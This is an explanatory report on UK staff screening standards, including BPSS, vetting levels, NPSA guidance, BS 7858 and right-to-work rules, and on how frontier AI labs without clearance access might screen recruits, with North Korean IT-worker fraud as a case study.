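# Screening Staff Without Security Clearance: The UK Baseline Standard, Trusted Research Guidance and Frontier AI Labs

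## How Britain screens staff without security clearance

Personnel screening means the checks an employer makes before trusting a new recruit with its property or information. Britain has two systems. In national security vetting, the government investigates a person, using sources that include police and Security Service (MI5) records, and then grants or refuses a security clearance. In ordinary screening, the employer runs the checks itself or pays a firm to run them, and sees no police intelligence or MI5 files. The government has a standard version of ordinary screening for its own workforce, called the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). It consists of four checks, on identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent convictions (those that the law still lets most employers ask about).

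Much sensitive work falls outside the vetting system. A university may hire a postdoctoral researcher in a field with military uses, or a company may hire an engineer who within a week will be able to copy its most valuable software. If the post carries no government clearance, the employer cannot ask MI5 what it knows about the recruit, however much damage the recruit could do. The same applies to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. These employers have to rely on their own checks, and BPSS is the obvious template because the government publishes it in full.

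### Who can obtain national security vetting

UK Security Vetting (UKSV), a unit within the Cabinet Office, carries out most national security vetting, but it does not choose whom to vet. The department responsible for a post decides which level of clearance the post needs. The levels below come from the UK government's official guide, *National security vetting*.

| Level | Typical post | What the level adds |
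|---|---|---|
| Accreditation Check (AC) | Unescorted work in the restricted area of an airport | A search of government records; five years of history |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) or Level 1B | Work near public figures or sites at risk of terrorist attack | A security questionnaire, spent convictions and MI5 records |
| Security Check (SC) | Long-term, frequent access to SECRET material | Credit and financial history |
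| Enhanced Security Check (eSC) | Certain posts that SC does not cover well enough, such as those with SECRET codeword material | A detailed interview and a full review of finances, including a partner's |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Frequent access to TOP SECRET material | Interviews with referees and further enquiries |
| Enhanced Developed Vetting (eDV) | A very small number of agreed posts | Questions on family and travel; an interview with a supervisor |

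AC stands apart, as an aviation scheme. From CTC up to DV, the candidate must also pass BPSS.

The highest levels of clearance differ most from ordinary screening. A full vetting interview usually lasts about three hours. The themes listed in the applicants' part of UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* include loyalty, family influences, money, general political views and foreign travel, none of which the four BPSS checks cover. DV can take over six months, while BPSS takes weeks or less, according to *Government security vetting*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. UKSV tells applicants that a clearance does not guarantee future reliability, which is why the sponsoring organisation has to keep each one under review.

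### Why a private lab cannot apply

People cannot apply for clearance themselves. A sponsor has to open the application and confirm that the role requires clearance and that the employer has done the BPSS checks. UK Security Vetting warns in the sponsors' section of *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that it will return any application without a valid sponsor.

To get a sponsor account, a person asks their Departmental Security Authority, the office that handles security for a government department. At a company that already holds a Facility Security Clearance, they ask the company's Site Security Controller. This clearance is the government's assurance that a supplier's site can protect classified material, and a company cannot request it for itself. Under the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Facility Security Clearance Policy and Guidance* (2024), the contracting authority, such as a government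 department buying the work, must sponsor it.

Some established contractors may sponsor their own employees through the Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA) scheme. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) includes other routes, mainly sponsorship by the contracting authority. IPSA's entry conditions would exclude most technology companies. The government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021) requires applicants to have an existing contract with a customer such as the Ministry of Defence. They also need at least 20 vetted staff, or a forecast that they will have them within three years of meeting the scheme's standards.

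A private AI lab with no government contract cannot obtain national security vetting for its staff, because every route starts from a government body that needs the work done or the post protected. This is an inference from general rules, which do not mention AI labs. Hiring people who already hold a clearance does not solve the problem. The sponsoring authority, rather than the individual, owns the clearance and has to tell UKSV when the holder leaves. The lab also could not look up a recruit's status, because access to the lookup service needs the same official approval as a sponsor account.

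A government contract can allow a firm to get some of its staff cleared. UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* tells contractors that they need no clearance to bid for government work and that requests for clearance come up during the contracting process. According to the UK Space Agency's *Clearance and Classification* (2025), clearances for company staff typically begin with a government contract and a Security Aspects Letter, which specifies which roles need clearance and at what level. A lab that tested models for a department on classified premises could presumably get the testers cleared, but the colleagues who train its commercial models would still have no sponsor.

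The government could also decide to bring labs into the vetting system. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) includes the national infrastructure and "security regulated industries", as well as government, among the areas where vetting may be necessary. Civil nuclear power is the clearest case, with inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessing how operators handle both pre-employment screening and national security vetting. One of the official criteria for SC would also suit a lab fairly well, because it covers people who have no regular access to SECRET material but could cause the same degree of damage. An engineer with access to a powerful unreleased model might fit that description. But the criterion can be applied only if a department is responsible for the post, and no department is responsible for a purely commercial one.

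### What BPSS is for and whom it binds

In version 7.0 of the standard, the UK government (2024) gives BPSS three purposes: to ensure that people are entitled to take up the job, to protect the government estate and its assets, and to provide a basis for vetting where a post needs it. The government lists identity fraud, illegal working and false employment histories as examples of risks. It does not list espionage, but it does mention that failing to deal with the listed risks could lead to the loss of sensitive information.

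The standard covers everyone who works in or for government, including civil servants, members of the armed forces, temporary staff, contractors and suppliers. It is a policy rather than an Act of Parliament, and is part of GovS 007, the government's wider internal security standard. Its mandatory clauses bind departments, which pass them on to suppliers by contract. A company with no government work does not have to follow the standard, but like any employer it must comply with immigration law and the law on old convictions.

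BPSS replaced an earlier "Basic Check" in 2006, according to Security Cleared Jobs' *Everything you need to know about BPSS clearance*. This job board is a weak source for the date, but the official version history, in the UK government's *HMG Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2018), begins only with version 1.0 in December 2008. The main change came in May 2009, when a committee of officials made full implementation a core mandatory requirement, with a check for unspent convictions on every recruit. Version 7.0, dated June 2024, was still the published version in September 2026, when the Cabinet Office's page for the standard, *Government baseline personnel security standard* (2014), listed no later update.

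The government shows how far it trusts these checks by what it lets people see once they have passed. It sorts its information into three classes by the harm a leak would do. According to the Institute for Government's summary, a leak of OFFICIAL material would cause no more than moderate damage. A leak of SECRET material could threaten a life or damage the country's security, and a leak of TOP SECRET material could cause loss of life or exceptionally grave damage to the armed forces.

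Staff who have passed only the BPSS can access OFFICIAL material. They may see SECRET material only in exceptional cases, under supervision, and after a security team has agreed in writing; anyone who needs regular access must be vetted. They may not access TOP SECRET material or hold any role that could give them a comprehensive picture of a SECRET plan, policy or project, even if they wouldn't routinely handle the documents.

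A private company's files carry no government classification, so this ceiling does not apply to them, but it is still a useful benchmark. If a company's secrets could do as much harm as SECRET material and it relies on BPSS checks alone, it is trusting those checks more than the government is willing to.

### Copying the checks without conferring a clearance

Private employers are free to copy BPSS, and official policy encourages something close to it. The Cabinet Office described BPSS as best practice in recruitment controls and noted that the government's protective security advisers recommended similar measures across the national infrastructure. Departments may hand the whole process to a supplier, including the decision to grant BPSS, so private firms already run these checks on the government's behalf.

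BPSS is not a security clearance, even when a government department runs the check, and version 7.0 of the standard is explicit about this. Recruiters nevertheless write of "BPSS clearance", and the Institute for Government lists BPSS among the levels of vetting. A clearance has a sponsor who owns it and a review deadline, and the authorities can withdraw it. BPSS has no validity period, and nobody can withdraw it because it is only a pre-employment check. If concerns arise later, the employer has to manage the risk by other means.

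Passing a company's own version of the checks therefore counts only with that company. If the recruit later joins a government department, the department must check their identity and right to work again, and must run all four checks if they have never been through BPSS itself.

### The agencies that advise private employers

Most official advice on this subject for employers outside the vetting system comes from two bodies within the intelligence agencies. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, advises organisations on physical and personnel security. It was called the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) until 2023, and that name still appears in older documents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on cyber security. Since 2019 the two have jointly issued *Trusted Research*, guidance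 on protecting research from theft, misuse and foreign interference, with separate editions for academics, university leaders and industry.

NPSA and NCSC present the guidance as "advice and guidance", and an employer that disregards it breaks no law, although some of the subjects it touches on, such as export control, are covered by binding law. It does not give employers access to the agencies' files. Universities have still taken it up widely. In a survey by ARMA, the professional association for research managers, 84% of research organisations had begun to adapt their processes to the risks it describes. The figure does not show whether those changes stopped anyone.

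### What a frontier lab has to protect

A frontier lab's most valuable possessions are the files containing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training, and the lab may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. Theft of an unreleased model's weights is more serious because it would give the thief abilities that no outsider can yet buy, possibly before the lab has finished its safety work. Training methods are harder to define. They include code and data recipes, but also knowledge of what worked and what failed, and an employee can remember much of that knowledge and take it elsewhere without copying any files.

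Security advisers define an insider as someone who uses, or intends to use, legitimate access to an organisation's assets for unauthorised purposes. Staff matter so much to security because defences against outside hackers do little against a person whose job is to work with an AI model's weights.

The government already treats the sector as a target. In his annual threat update in October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, told technology start-ups to "expect to be spied on by foreign actors and sort your cybersecurity" (Koopman, 2026, *'Expect to be spied on'*). His warning was about technology firms in general and the remedy he gave was cyber security, so it is only indirect evidence about recruits. McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, but its task is to assess threats that come from AI, not to protect the companies that build it. Ministers announced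 a package of measures the same week. The headline measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) cover cyber defence, the reporting of AI incidents, preparation for incidents with autonomous agents, and the testing of new models, but not the vetting of lab employees.

Frontier labs hire researchers from many countries, which makes it harder to compensate for the lack of vetting. Foreign connections are ordinary in research. According to NPSA and NCSC, 60.4% of British research outputs in 2021 had an international co-author, and the most frequent partner countries between 2018 and 2021 were the United States, China and Germany. If a lab treated every such connection as a warning sign, it would have few people left to hire, but ignoring them all would mean missing the cases that Trusted Research is meant to prevent.

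Some staff might fail vetting even with a sponsor. Vetting depends on records, so under the Cabinet Office's 2018 policy candidates need to have lived in Britain long enough for meaningful checks, which may mean three to ten years depending on the level. Shorter residence does not necessarily rule a candidate out, but it gives the decision maker less information. The UK Space Agency says candidates also need an acceptable nationality profile, and that dual nationality with a restricted country, for example, could rule someone out. A researcher who moved to London last year might well fail the residence or nationality requirement. The BPSS checks are easier for such a person to complete, but they also rely on British records, and the British criminal records services cannot access convictions from abroad.

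## Choosing which checks each role needs

BPSS applies the same four checks to every post. A private employer can copy that approach, or it can identify the jobs in which someone could do the most harm and run more thorough checks on the people who fill them. NPSA favours the second approach and publishes a method for it.

### Assessing risk role by role

NPSA calls the method a role-based risk assessment. It covers posts rather than the people in them, so an employer can finish it before anyone applies. NPSA's *Role Based Security Risk Assessment* (2020) outlines the steps. The employer lists its critical assets, identifies who might attack them, and judges how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. It then reviews its existing defences and adds to them where they fall short.

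NPSA's *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023) explains the scoring. Staff who know the assets well consider examples of what an insider could do, under five headings: disclosing information without permission, corrupting a process (for example, to commit fraud), giving outsiders access, physical sabotage and electronic sabotage. They score each example's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, record the assumptions behind both scores, and note which roles would make the act possible. Then they plot the risks on a five-by-five grid and sort them by priority. NPSA advises reviewing the results at least once a year.

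NPSA's *Illustrative Role-based Risk Assessment case study in a Small Medium Enterprise* uses a fictional manufacturer with about 500 staff. The risk that someone sends research data to a competitor scores 3 for likelihood, partly because rivals are trying to hire the research team, and 4 for impact, because the data puts the company ahead of them. The case study gives this risk top priority and lists the research team and IT support as the roles involved. The risk that someone creates a fake employee record to draw wages scores only 1 for likelihood and 2 for impact, since a senior colleague has to authorise every new record.

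The exercise identifies roles that a list of senior or technical posts would miss. IT support, which this company contracts out, is listed beside all five disclosure risks, and cleaners and visitors are listed beside sabotage of the production line. The asset list alone would also have misled the company. It marks the research data as not critical because the work is at an early stage, yet a leak of that data ranks among the most urgent risks.

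Employers should treat the ranking with some caution. In the example, the sale of staff records (likelihood 2, impact 4) ranks below a leak of the customer database to a British rival (likelihood 4, impact 2). A manufacturer can accept that order, but an employer whose worst loss would be irreversible should not rank that loss lower because it is unlikely. NPSA recommends keeping very high-impact risks among the top priorities.

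Employers have to decide for themselves which checks their risk scores justify, because NPSA offers no table that converts a priority into a level of screening. In its example of a fictional company, the remedies are an awareness campaign, closer auditing of the databases and a pass system for the factory floor. None of these is a background check, and a background check would be useless against some risks, such as an honest employee attaching the wrong file to an email, which has already happened at the company.

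### NPSA's three levels of screening

NPSA's *Employment Screening* (2023) sets out three levels of checks for employers to match to their roles. Each level includes everything in the level below. NPSA wrote the guidance mainly for the national infrastructure but encourages other businesses to use it.

| Level | Checks |
|---|---|
| Minimum | Identity; residency and right to work; a form on which applicants declare their own criminal record |
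| Medium | Adds a basic criminal record certificate; the most recent academic qualifications; relevant professional qualifications; a reference from the most recent employer, with dates (at least three years, preferably five); a media search |
| High | Adds confirmation from employers of dates, posts held and reasons for leaving; references from line managers if possible; financial enquiries |

The minimum level is weaker than its name suggests because it relies on a form the applicant signs about unspent convictions and doesn't cover past employment. The employer can confirm a false answer only by applying for a basic certificate, which draws on official records. The medium level is the nearest equivalent to BPSS, since both include an official criminal record check and three years of employment history, but the medium level adds a media search. No level covers money from a foreign state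 or obligations to one, which Trusted Research addresses.

### Financial and media checks

NPSA does not regard financial checks as a core part of screening and expects employers to use them mostly for sensitive posts, especially those that involve handling money. These checks range from a search for county court judgments (CCJs, court orders to pay a debt) and bankruptcies to a full credit history. An employer can also search Companies House, the official company register, for directorships.

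NPSA advises employers to decide in advance what financial record would be unacceptable, and to give weight to serious efforts to repay debts. It also notes, in discussing identity checks, that people new to Britain may have little credit history because they have no bank account or credit cards here. A clean financial check on a researcher who arrived last year is therefore weak evidence of financial reliability.

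A media search covers what applicants have published online about themselves and what others have published about them. It can help to confirm an identity, reveal a conflict of interest or show that someone is careless with information. For a researcher, it could turn up a second post at another institution that the CV omits. But the employer may find someone else with the same name, or an accusation that nobody can verify, and recruiters may mistake something they merely dislike for a security concern. Employers should therefore search only if they have a good reason. NPSA tells them to search only publicly accessible material, to warn applicants beforehand, to let them discuss what comes up, and never to base a decision on the search alone.

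### BS 7858, the private-sector standard

Many private employers follow BS 7858, a code of practice from the British Standards Institution. It began in the security industry, but BSI explains that the 2019 revision widened it to any workplace where an insider could steal or damage valuable assets, including laboratories and IT infrastructure. That edition is still in force. A catalogue entry for BSI's *Screening of individuals working in a secure environment* (2019) marks it as the latest, although the entry gives a publication date of December 2022.

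*Technical Bulletin No 0049* (2019), from the National Security Inspectorate (NSI), which audits security companies, quotes the main clauses of BS 7858. The employer first confirms the applicant's identity and address, checks their name against sanctions lists and fraud databases, and looks up public financial records. It then confirms a continuous career record for the past three years. These checks make up what the standard calls limited screening, after which the recruit may start work on a conditional contract. Full screening goes back at least five years, or ten where a longer period is necessary. NPSA's guide gives three years as the minimum period under BS 7858, but that is only the period the employer must check before the recruit starts.

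Under BS 7858, no period of more than 31 days may remain unverified. If evidence cannot be found, a sworn declaration by the recruit can cover one gap of up to six months in the most recent five years, provided top management approves in writing beforehand. Money problems do not automatically exclude an applicant. If an applicant has county court judgments of more than £10,000 or is bankrupt, the employer must hear the applicant's explanation, and then a senior or authorised person must sign to accept the risk. The signed acceptance is one of the standard's better features because it records who took the decision.

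| | BPSS (version 7.0) | BS 7858:2019 | NPSA high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | At least three years | Five years, or ten where necessary | At least three years; five for full screening |
| Longest unexplained gap | Under six months in total | 31 days | No fixed limit; the employer sets one |
| Criminal record check | Official check for unspent convictions | Official disclosure, police letter or security industry licence | Applicant's declaration and official check for unspent convictions |
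| Financial check | None | Public records of CCJs and bankruptcy; not a credit check | Yes; the employer chooses which |
| Media search | None | Optional | Yes |
| Work before completion | Normally no | Yes, after limited screening; the rest within 12 weeks (16 for ten-year screening), plus up to four more | Preferably no; otherwise with controlled access or supervision |

If someone has passed BPSS before, the UK government allows a department to take them on once it has checked their identity and right to work, and to run any further checks within three months.

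BS 7858 is the strictest of the three on a person's history but the loosest on timing. With the extension, a recruit could work for 16 weeks, or 20 under ten-year screening, before the employer finishes the checks. That is tolerable for a guard whom colleagues can watch, but not for someone with immediate access to sensitive files. An employer that adopts BS 7858 for such a post should keep its long history check and strict limit on gaps, but follow NPSA on timing by withholding sensitive access until the checks are complete.

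### What the checks cost and how long they take

A basic criminal record check is cheap and quick. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which issues certificates for England and Wales, cut its fee from £21.50 to £20 on 5 October 2026, according to its announcement. DBS's *Police Performance Information* (2026) gives an average processing time of 0.9 days for June, and Care England's *DBS processing times and police performance* (2026) gives 0.7 days for July. Enhanced checks, which can include local police information, cost £41 and took about 13 days, but the law reserves them for certain kinds of work, such as caring for vulnerable adults.

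Intermediaries add their own charges. Devon County Council's *DBS checking fees* lists a handling fee of £13.30 plus VAT for each online application from April 2026, which would bring a basic check to about £36.

Checking references and qualifications takes longer. NPSA warns that a university may need several weeks to confirm a degree, and that overseas checks need extra time for translation and differences in record keeping. Employers can do little about these delays except start early, because they depend on other organisations.

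A reliable price for a complete package is harder to find. The largest published figure is £1.34 million before VAT, for a public contract for BPSS-style screening described in UKSBS's *Employee Screening Services* (2025). UK Shared Business Services, which buys services for public bodies, awarded the contract for two years from May 2026, with options for two more. The notice doesn't give the number of checks, so readers can't calculate a price per person from it.

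### One standard or graded checks

A single standard is simple to run because the personnel department needs only one procedure. Nobody can complain of being singled out, and staff who move to a more sensitive post need no further checks. It also protects an employer that misjudges which posts are sensitive. *New Paper Addresses Identity Gaps in High-Impact Support Roles* (2026), from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American industry association, raises this problem, warning that uncleared staff in IT, finance and administration may go through weaker identity checks than cleared colleagues even when they can reach source code or sensitive systems.

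NPSA objects to identical checks for every role because they can delay recruitment unnecessarily. A more serious problem is that they intrude more than some jobs justify. NPSA also tells employers not to ask for information irrelevant to the post, and it is hard to see why a receptionist's credit history would be relevant. A uniform standard can therefore include only checks that are justified for the least sensitive job, which leaves it too weak for the most sensitive one. Graded checks avoid this by limiting the intrusive questions to a few posts.

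But replacing an official certificate with the applicant's own declaration, as NPSA's minimum level does, saves only £20 and less than a day of average processing time. That saving doesn't justify the weaker check for any post with access to the company's systems. Most employers with something serious to protect would do better to give everyone checks at least equal to BPSS, and to add the financial and media checks only for roles that the risk assessment connects with the most severe harm.

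The level of screening then has to depend on what each role can access. Loughborough University's *BPSS Guidance* (2025) requires BPSS for staff whose work with an outside partner needs access to government assets, and makes the department responsible for the right level of check. That satisfies the government, but it ties the requirement to who owns the asset. A university or company that used no other criterion could leave its own most valuable research with lighter checks. Employers also need to screen people again when they move into more sensitive jobs, because otherwise someone could join in a lightly checked post and then transfer.

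### Contractors, agency staff and screening firms

NPSA says contractors should go through the same checks as permanent employees with the same access. The employer can carry out the checks itself, require the agency supplying the workers to do them, or specify in the contract that a specialist screening firm will. The employer has the most control when it does the checks itself. An agency knows its own workers, but it earns money by placing them, so its checks need closer auditing.

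When an agency does the screening, NPSA advises a contract that specifies the checks for each post, gives the employer a right to audit them, and sets financial penalties for inadequate screening. The same terms should bind subcontractors. The employer and agency should also exchange names and photographs, so that the employer can confirm that the person who arrives is the one the agency screened. When a contractor returns for another job, the employer should ask what has changed since the last one, and may need to repeat the whole screening process after a long absence. A contractor the employer cannot screen to the usual standard needs an escort or restricted access.

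Specialist firms can be quicker than an in-house team and may have staff who speak the languages needed for overseas checks. Their quality varies, and NPSA notes that competition pushes them to produce results fast. The UKSBS contract attracted 17 bids, so this pressure is probably real. NPSA suggests asking a firm which records it can access, how it handles inconsistent results and how it screens its own staff.

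Official rules differ on who may take the final decision. NPSA reserves it for the employer. Under BS 7858, the employer keeps ultimate responsibility and must review the completed file, even when it comes from a recruit's previous employer. A department may, however, let a supplier grant BPSS. The nuclear regulator, ONR, accepts such arrangements only with safeguards. According to its *Pre-employment screening and national security vetting* (2025), ONR wants to see the supplier's accreditations, a risk assessment of the purchase, a list of findings the supplier must refer back before deciding, and a way to show the supplier is keeping to the contract.

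The list of findings that a screening firm refers back to the employer is worth copying even where no regulator asks for it. The firm can find a missing reference or conflicting dates, but it seldom knows the post well enough to judge whether they matter. The employer does, and it bears the loss if the judgement is wrong.

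## Carrying out the four baseline checks

An employer following BPSS starts the checks when a candidate accepts a provisional offer, and makes a formal offer only once the candidate has passed. The UK government does not allow departments to use the checks to narrow down a list of applicants. A candidate who refuses the checks loses the offer.

The identity check comes first because the other three depend on it. A good reference or a clean criminal record certificate is worthless if it belongs to someone other than the person who starts work. NPSA therefore tells employers not to start any other checks until they are satisfied about the person's identity.

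### Identity

The employer has to confirm the candidate's full name, date of birth and address, and compare the photograph on an official document with the candidate's face. A passport normally covers everything except the address, for which a bank statement or utility bill will do. If the candidate has no photo ID, BPSS allows the employer to accept a signed photograph and statement from a professional, or someone else of good standing, who has known the candidate for at least two years. NPSA recommends three years. The employer has to contact that person and confirm that they wrote the statement.

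Staff can find basic forgeries by inspecting original documents, with an ultraviolet lamp and a magnifying glass if necessary, but NPSA admits that often only experts can identify sophisticated ones. Birth certificates may have few or no security features, and inspecting a genuine passport won't reveal that someone used a false birth certificate to get it.

An employer can also check identity electronically by searching, or paying a firm to search, for the candidate's name, date of birth and addresses in sources such as credit records and the electoral register. A real person usually leaves a long and varied trail of records, so a short or thin one suggests that the identity may be invented. But the search shows only that the identity exists, and the candidate may have stolen it. NPSA therefore advises questioning candidates about details the search found, such as an old address, which an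 impostor may not know. It also recommends combining the paper and electronic methods for at least some posts. Recent arrivals in Britain will have few records anyway, so the employer has to rely more on their documents.

Under BPSS, employers can also use a government-approved digital service, which checks the document by software. The employer must still compare the photograph in the results with the person who arrives for work. This is the most important step because detecting forged documents does not stop someone from doing the job after another person has passed the check.

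### North Korean IT workers as a test case

North Korea has exploited that weakness on a large scale. Its IT workers use false identities to get remote jobs abroad and send home wages that help pay for nuclear weapons and missiles. The US Treasury estimated that these schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple governments issue joint alert on North Korean IT workers*. Computing's *UK companies told* describes Britain as one of the main targets.

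*Okta warns of North Korean fraud in remote tech hiring* (Salivio, 2026) reported in February that the identity-management firm Okta had linked more than 130 false personas to approaches to over 5,000 organisations. In August, *North Korean-linked fraud targets 1,100 remote jobs* (Salivio, 2026) described a smaller group tracked by the intelligence firm Recorded Future. Its operators used at least 22 personas and identity documents generated by an illicit service to apply to more than 1,100 companies, sometimes sending 60 applications in a day. These figures count targeted employers, so they don't show how many people got jobs.

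A Canadian case shows more clearly how a hire happens. Canadian HR Reporter's *Suspected North Korean operatives worked for B.C. government* (2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster CBC into four programmers who worked on British Columbia's business registry. The province hired them between 2023 and 2025 through a local staffing firm. The first, who used the name Kevin Zhang, recommended the other three as former colleagues. The firm's owner said the hiring was remote and the province made the final decisions, after what would have been a 30-minute interview about technical skills.

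The evidence against Zhang was easy to spot. CBC found two fake Chinese passports, with names that appeared altered, in an online profile he had used for the work. The headshot on his CV website did not match the passport photographs. Email records also showed all four developers repeatedly changing their bank details. The link to North Korea is strongly suspected but unproven. The suspicion is strong because several private investigators already knew of Zhang, though they worked in different industries and each had only some of the information.

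Some of the forgeries in other cases were just as crude. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) reports on five cases that the security firm Huntress investigated this year. Two employees of one company had submitted Chinese identity cards with the same validity dates and addresses on the same street. The photographs of the backs showed identical damage because both were of the same card. Either identity card might have passed if a recruiter had not compared it with the other. Elsewhere, three workers' accounts were busiest at midnight UTC, which is nine in the morning in Pyongyang. The five suspects worked in IT, sales and marketing, and medicine, so an employer that scrutinises only its remote programmers would miss some of them.

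South Korean police have now also disclosed their first case at a domestic company. *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026) reports that the company hired the worker under a false identity last year.

A face-to-face meeting would have stopped some of these people, but it is not a complete defence. On 31 July 2026, Britain, the United States and several allies published a joint warning, which is on the website of the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3). According to the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (IC3, 2026), North Korean workers increasingly use stand-ins for job interviews, and even for meetings in person. Other accomplices run "laptop farms", where they receive employers' computers and let the real worker control them from abroad. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop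 Farms*, reports that the security firm Nisos got inside one such operation, which also used AI in its interviews.

The warning signs in the alert include:

- a face on a video call that does not match the photo ID, or a video feed that looks artificial;
- a refusal to join video calls at all;
- signs that several people share one account, such as a different person replying at different times of day;
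- payment details in someone else's name, or a request for payment in cryptocurrency;
- an offer to work for less than the market rate.

Clumsy language used to be a useful clue, but the alert notes that workers can now write convincingly with translation services and language models.

An employer therefore has to check the person's face several times. It can keep the photograph from the identity check, compare it with the person at the interview and on the first day, and hand over the laptop in person instead of posting it. If a stand-in attends all of these, the employer can only discover the switch later, by noticing that the person on its daily calls is someone else. That is a good reason to require remote staff with sensitive access to come into the office regularly.

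Most of these North Korean IT workers want a salary, but they can also steal data. OFSI, the Treasury's sanctions office, warned in its *Advisory on North Korean IT Workers* (2024) that they may gain privileged access to critical company information. It saw a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40 to 50% on the government's scale) that other North Korean hackers would then exploit that access. Gherson's *OFSI issues advisory on North Korean IT workers* explains that paying such a worker can also breach British financial sanctions, with penalties of up to seven years in prison.

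### Right to work

Immigration law requires every employer to check that a recruit may do the job. An employer that carries out the check correctly gains a "statutory excuse", which protects it from a civil penalty if the worker later turns out to have had no permission to work. The Home Office's *Employer's guide to right to work checks* (2026), in force since 1 October, sets out the current rules. The employer can check in one of three ways, depending largely on the candidate's nationality and documents.

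| Route | Who can use it | What the employer does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | People with an acceptable paper document, such as a British passport or a UK birth certificate with proof of a National Insurance number | Holds the original, examines it with the candidate present or on live video, and keeps a dated copy |
| Home Office online service | People with an eVisa, the digital record of immigration status | Enters the candidate's share code and date of birth, compares the photograph with the candidate, and saves the result |
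| Registered digital service | Mainly holders of British or Irish passports, including some up to six months out of date | Chooses a provider from the official register, compares the photograph with the candidate, and saves the result |

The employer must finish the check before the person starts work, and must keep the evidence throughout the employment and for two years afterwards. If the permission has an end date, the employer has to check again before it expires. If an application or appeal is still pending, the employer may have to ask the Home Office's Employer Checking Service. A positive answer protects the employer for six months.

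Someone can pass a manual check with a forged document or with another person's real one. The employer is liable for a false document only if an untrained person could reasonably have spotted it in a careful but brief inspection. The same test applies to a photograph of somebody else. An employer could therefore satisfy immigration law with an inspection that would miss a good forgery, so a company with valuable secrets should examine documents more closely than the law requires.

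The online service is much harder to deceive with forged documents, because its information comes straight from Home Office systems. A fraudster can still send a fake screenshot, so the employer must open the official employer page and enter the share code itself. A right-to-work share code begins with W and lasts 90 days. The other way to cheat is to use the code of somebody who does have permission, but the photograph should expose this. Forged Chinese passports like those in the Canadian case would be useless here, because a Chinese national with an eVisa must prove permission through the online record.

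The scheme covers only work done in the UK, so it does not protect against a contractor who claims to be working from another country. The rules also let an employer compare faces by video call, and manipulated video of the kind described in the July alert could defeat that check.

#### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty is £60,000 for each illegal worker. DavidsonMorris (2026), a law firm's guide from January, gives that as the limit for repeated breaches and £45,000 as the limit for a first breach. An employer that knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that it is employing someone illegally commits a crime, and its managers may face up to five years in prison and an unlimited fine. No statutory excuse protects an employer that knew. NPSA's screening guide, from April 2023, still gives the old maximums of £20,000 and two years in prison. Business Quarter's *Right to Work rules change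 for employers* (2026) advises companies to look for outdated rules like these in their manuals and their screening firms' procedures.

#### The extension to contractors

Until October 2026 the civil penalty scheme covered only people with a contract of employment. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 extended it to casual and agency workers, individual subcontractors and people who find work through online matching services, if they started on or after 1 October 2026. The duty to check generally falls on whoever has the direct contract with the worker, as NHS Employers' *Right to work extension scheme guidance* explains. For temporary agency workers, that is usually the agency.

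A company that uses another firm's workers to deliver a service it sells may also face penalties for those workers. An employer whose contract lets a worker send a substitute may face penalties for the substitute. Such companies can protect themselves by meeting requirements on contract terms, control of substitutes and identity verification. A client that buys services for internal use is generally outside this extended liability, according to Malik, Moncrieff and Young (2026), in *Draft right to work guidance clarifies the expanded regime*.

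These exemptions matter to a technology company that relies on contractors. If a software engineer works through their own limited company and invoices the client, the client generally has no legal duty to check the engineer's right to work, even though the engineer may receive the same passwords as an employee. BPSS covers contractors, and a private employer's checks should too.

#### Digital ID

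The government has changed its plans for digital identity several times. In September 2025 the then prime minister, Sir Keir Starmer, announced a national digital ID that would be mandatory for right-to-work checks by 2029. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, and in January 2026 the government dropped the compulsory element for British citizens, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government opens consultation on digital ID scheme* (2026). By July Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, had confirmed that there would be no digital ID scheme, according to Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026).

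When ministers dropped the plan for mandatory digital ID in January, a spokesperson said they still wanted all right-to-work checks to be digital. PublicTechnology's *Government ditches plan for mandatory digital ID in employment checks* (2026) reports the objection that paper checks leave no record and are open to fraud. Under the October rules, employers may still check paper documents, but any private digital provider they use must be on the official register. The UK Government's *Supplementary code for digital right to work checks* (2026) sets the standards for these providers, although certificates issued under earlier versions remain valid during the changeover.

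Employers must offer an alternative to candidates who lack a suitable passport or prefer not to use the digital route. They must also check everyone in the same way, including people they assume are British. Checking only those with foreign names or accents may be unlawful discrimination.

#### Permission to work and loyalty

An employer can learn very little about loyalty from a right-to-work check, however carefully it is done, so a lab that treats a pass as a security result is mistaken. The Home Office record shows whether someone may work, under what conditions and until when. It doesn't show who paid for the person's doctorate, whether they have promised to return to a foreign institute, or whether officials abroad could put pressure on their family. A British citizen who takes money from a foreign state can still pass by showing a passport, while a colleague on a two-year visa who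 has no such ties will face more paperwork only because the visa runs out.

### Employment history

To verify the three years of work or study that BPSS requires, the employer can use references from employers or records from PAYE, the system for deducting tax from wages in Britain. For self-employment, evidence may come from HMRC, the tax authority, or from an accountant, a bank or clients. A university can confirm a period of study.

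A PAYE tax record is good evidence that a British company paid the candidate over certain dates, but it doesn't show why they left or what they were like to work with. PAYE records also cover only British payrolls. BPSS allows candidates to supply the record themselves as a PDF, which is convenient but lets a dishonest candidate edit it first. A reference can cover more, and NPSA suggests asking for duties, salary and the reason for leaving as well as dates and job titles. However, many employers give only dates and a job title because they fear being sued over anything else.

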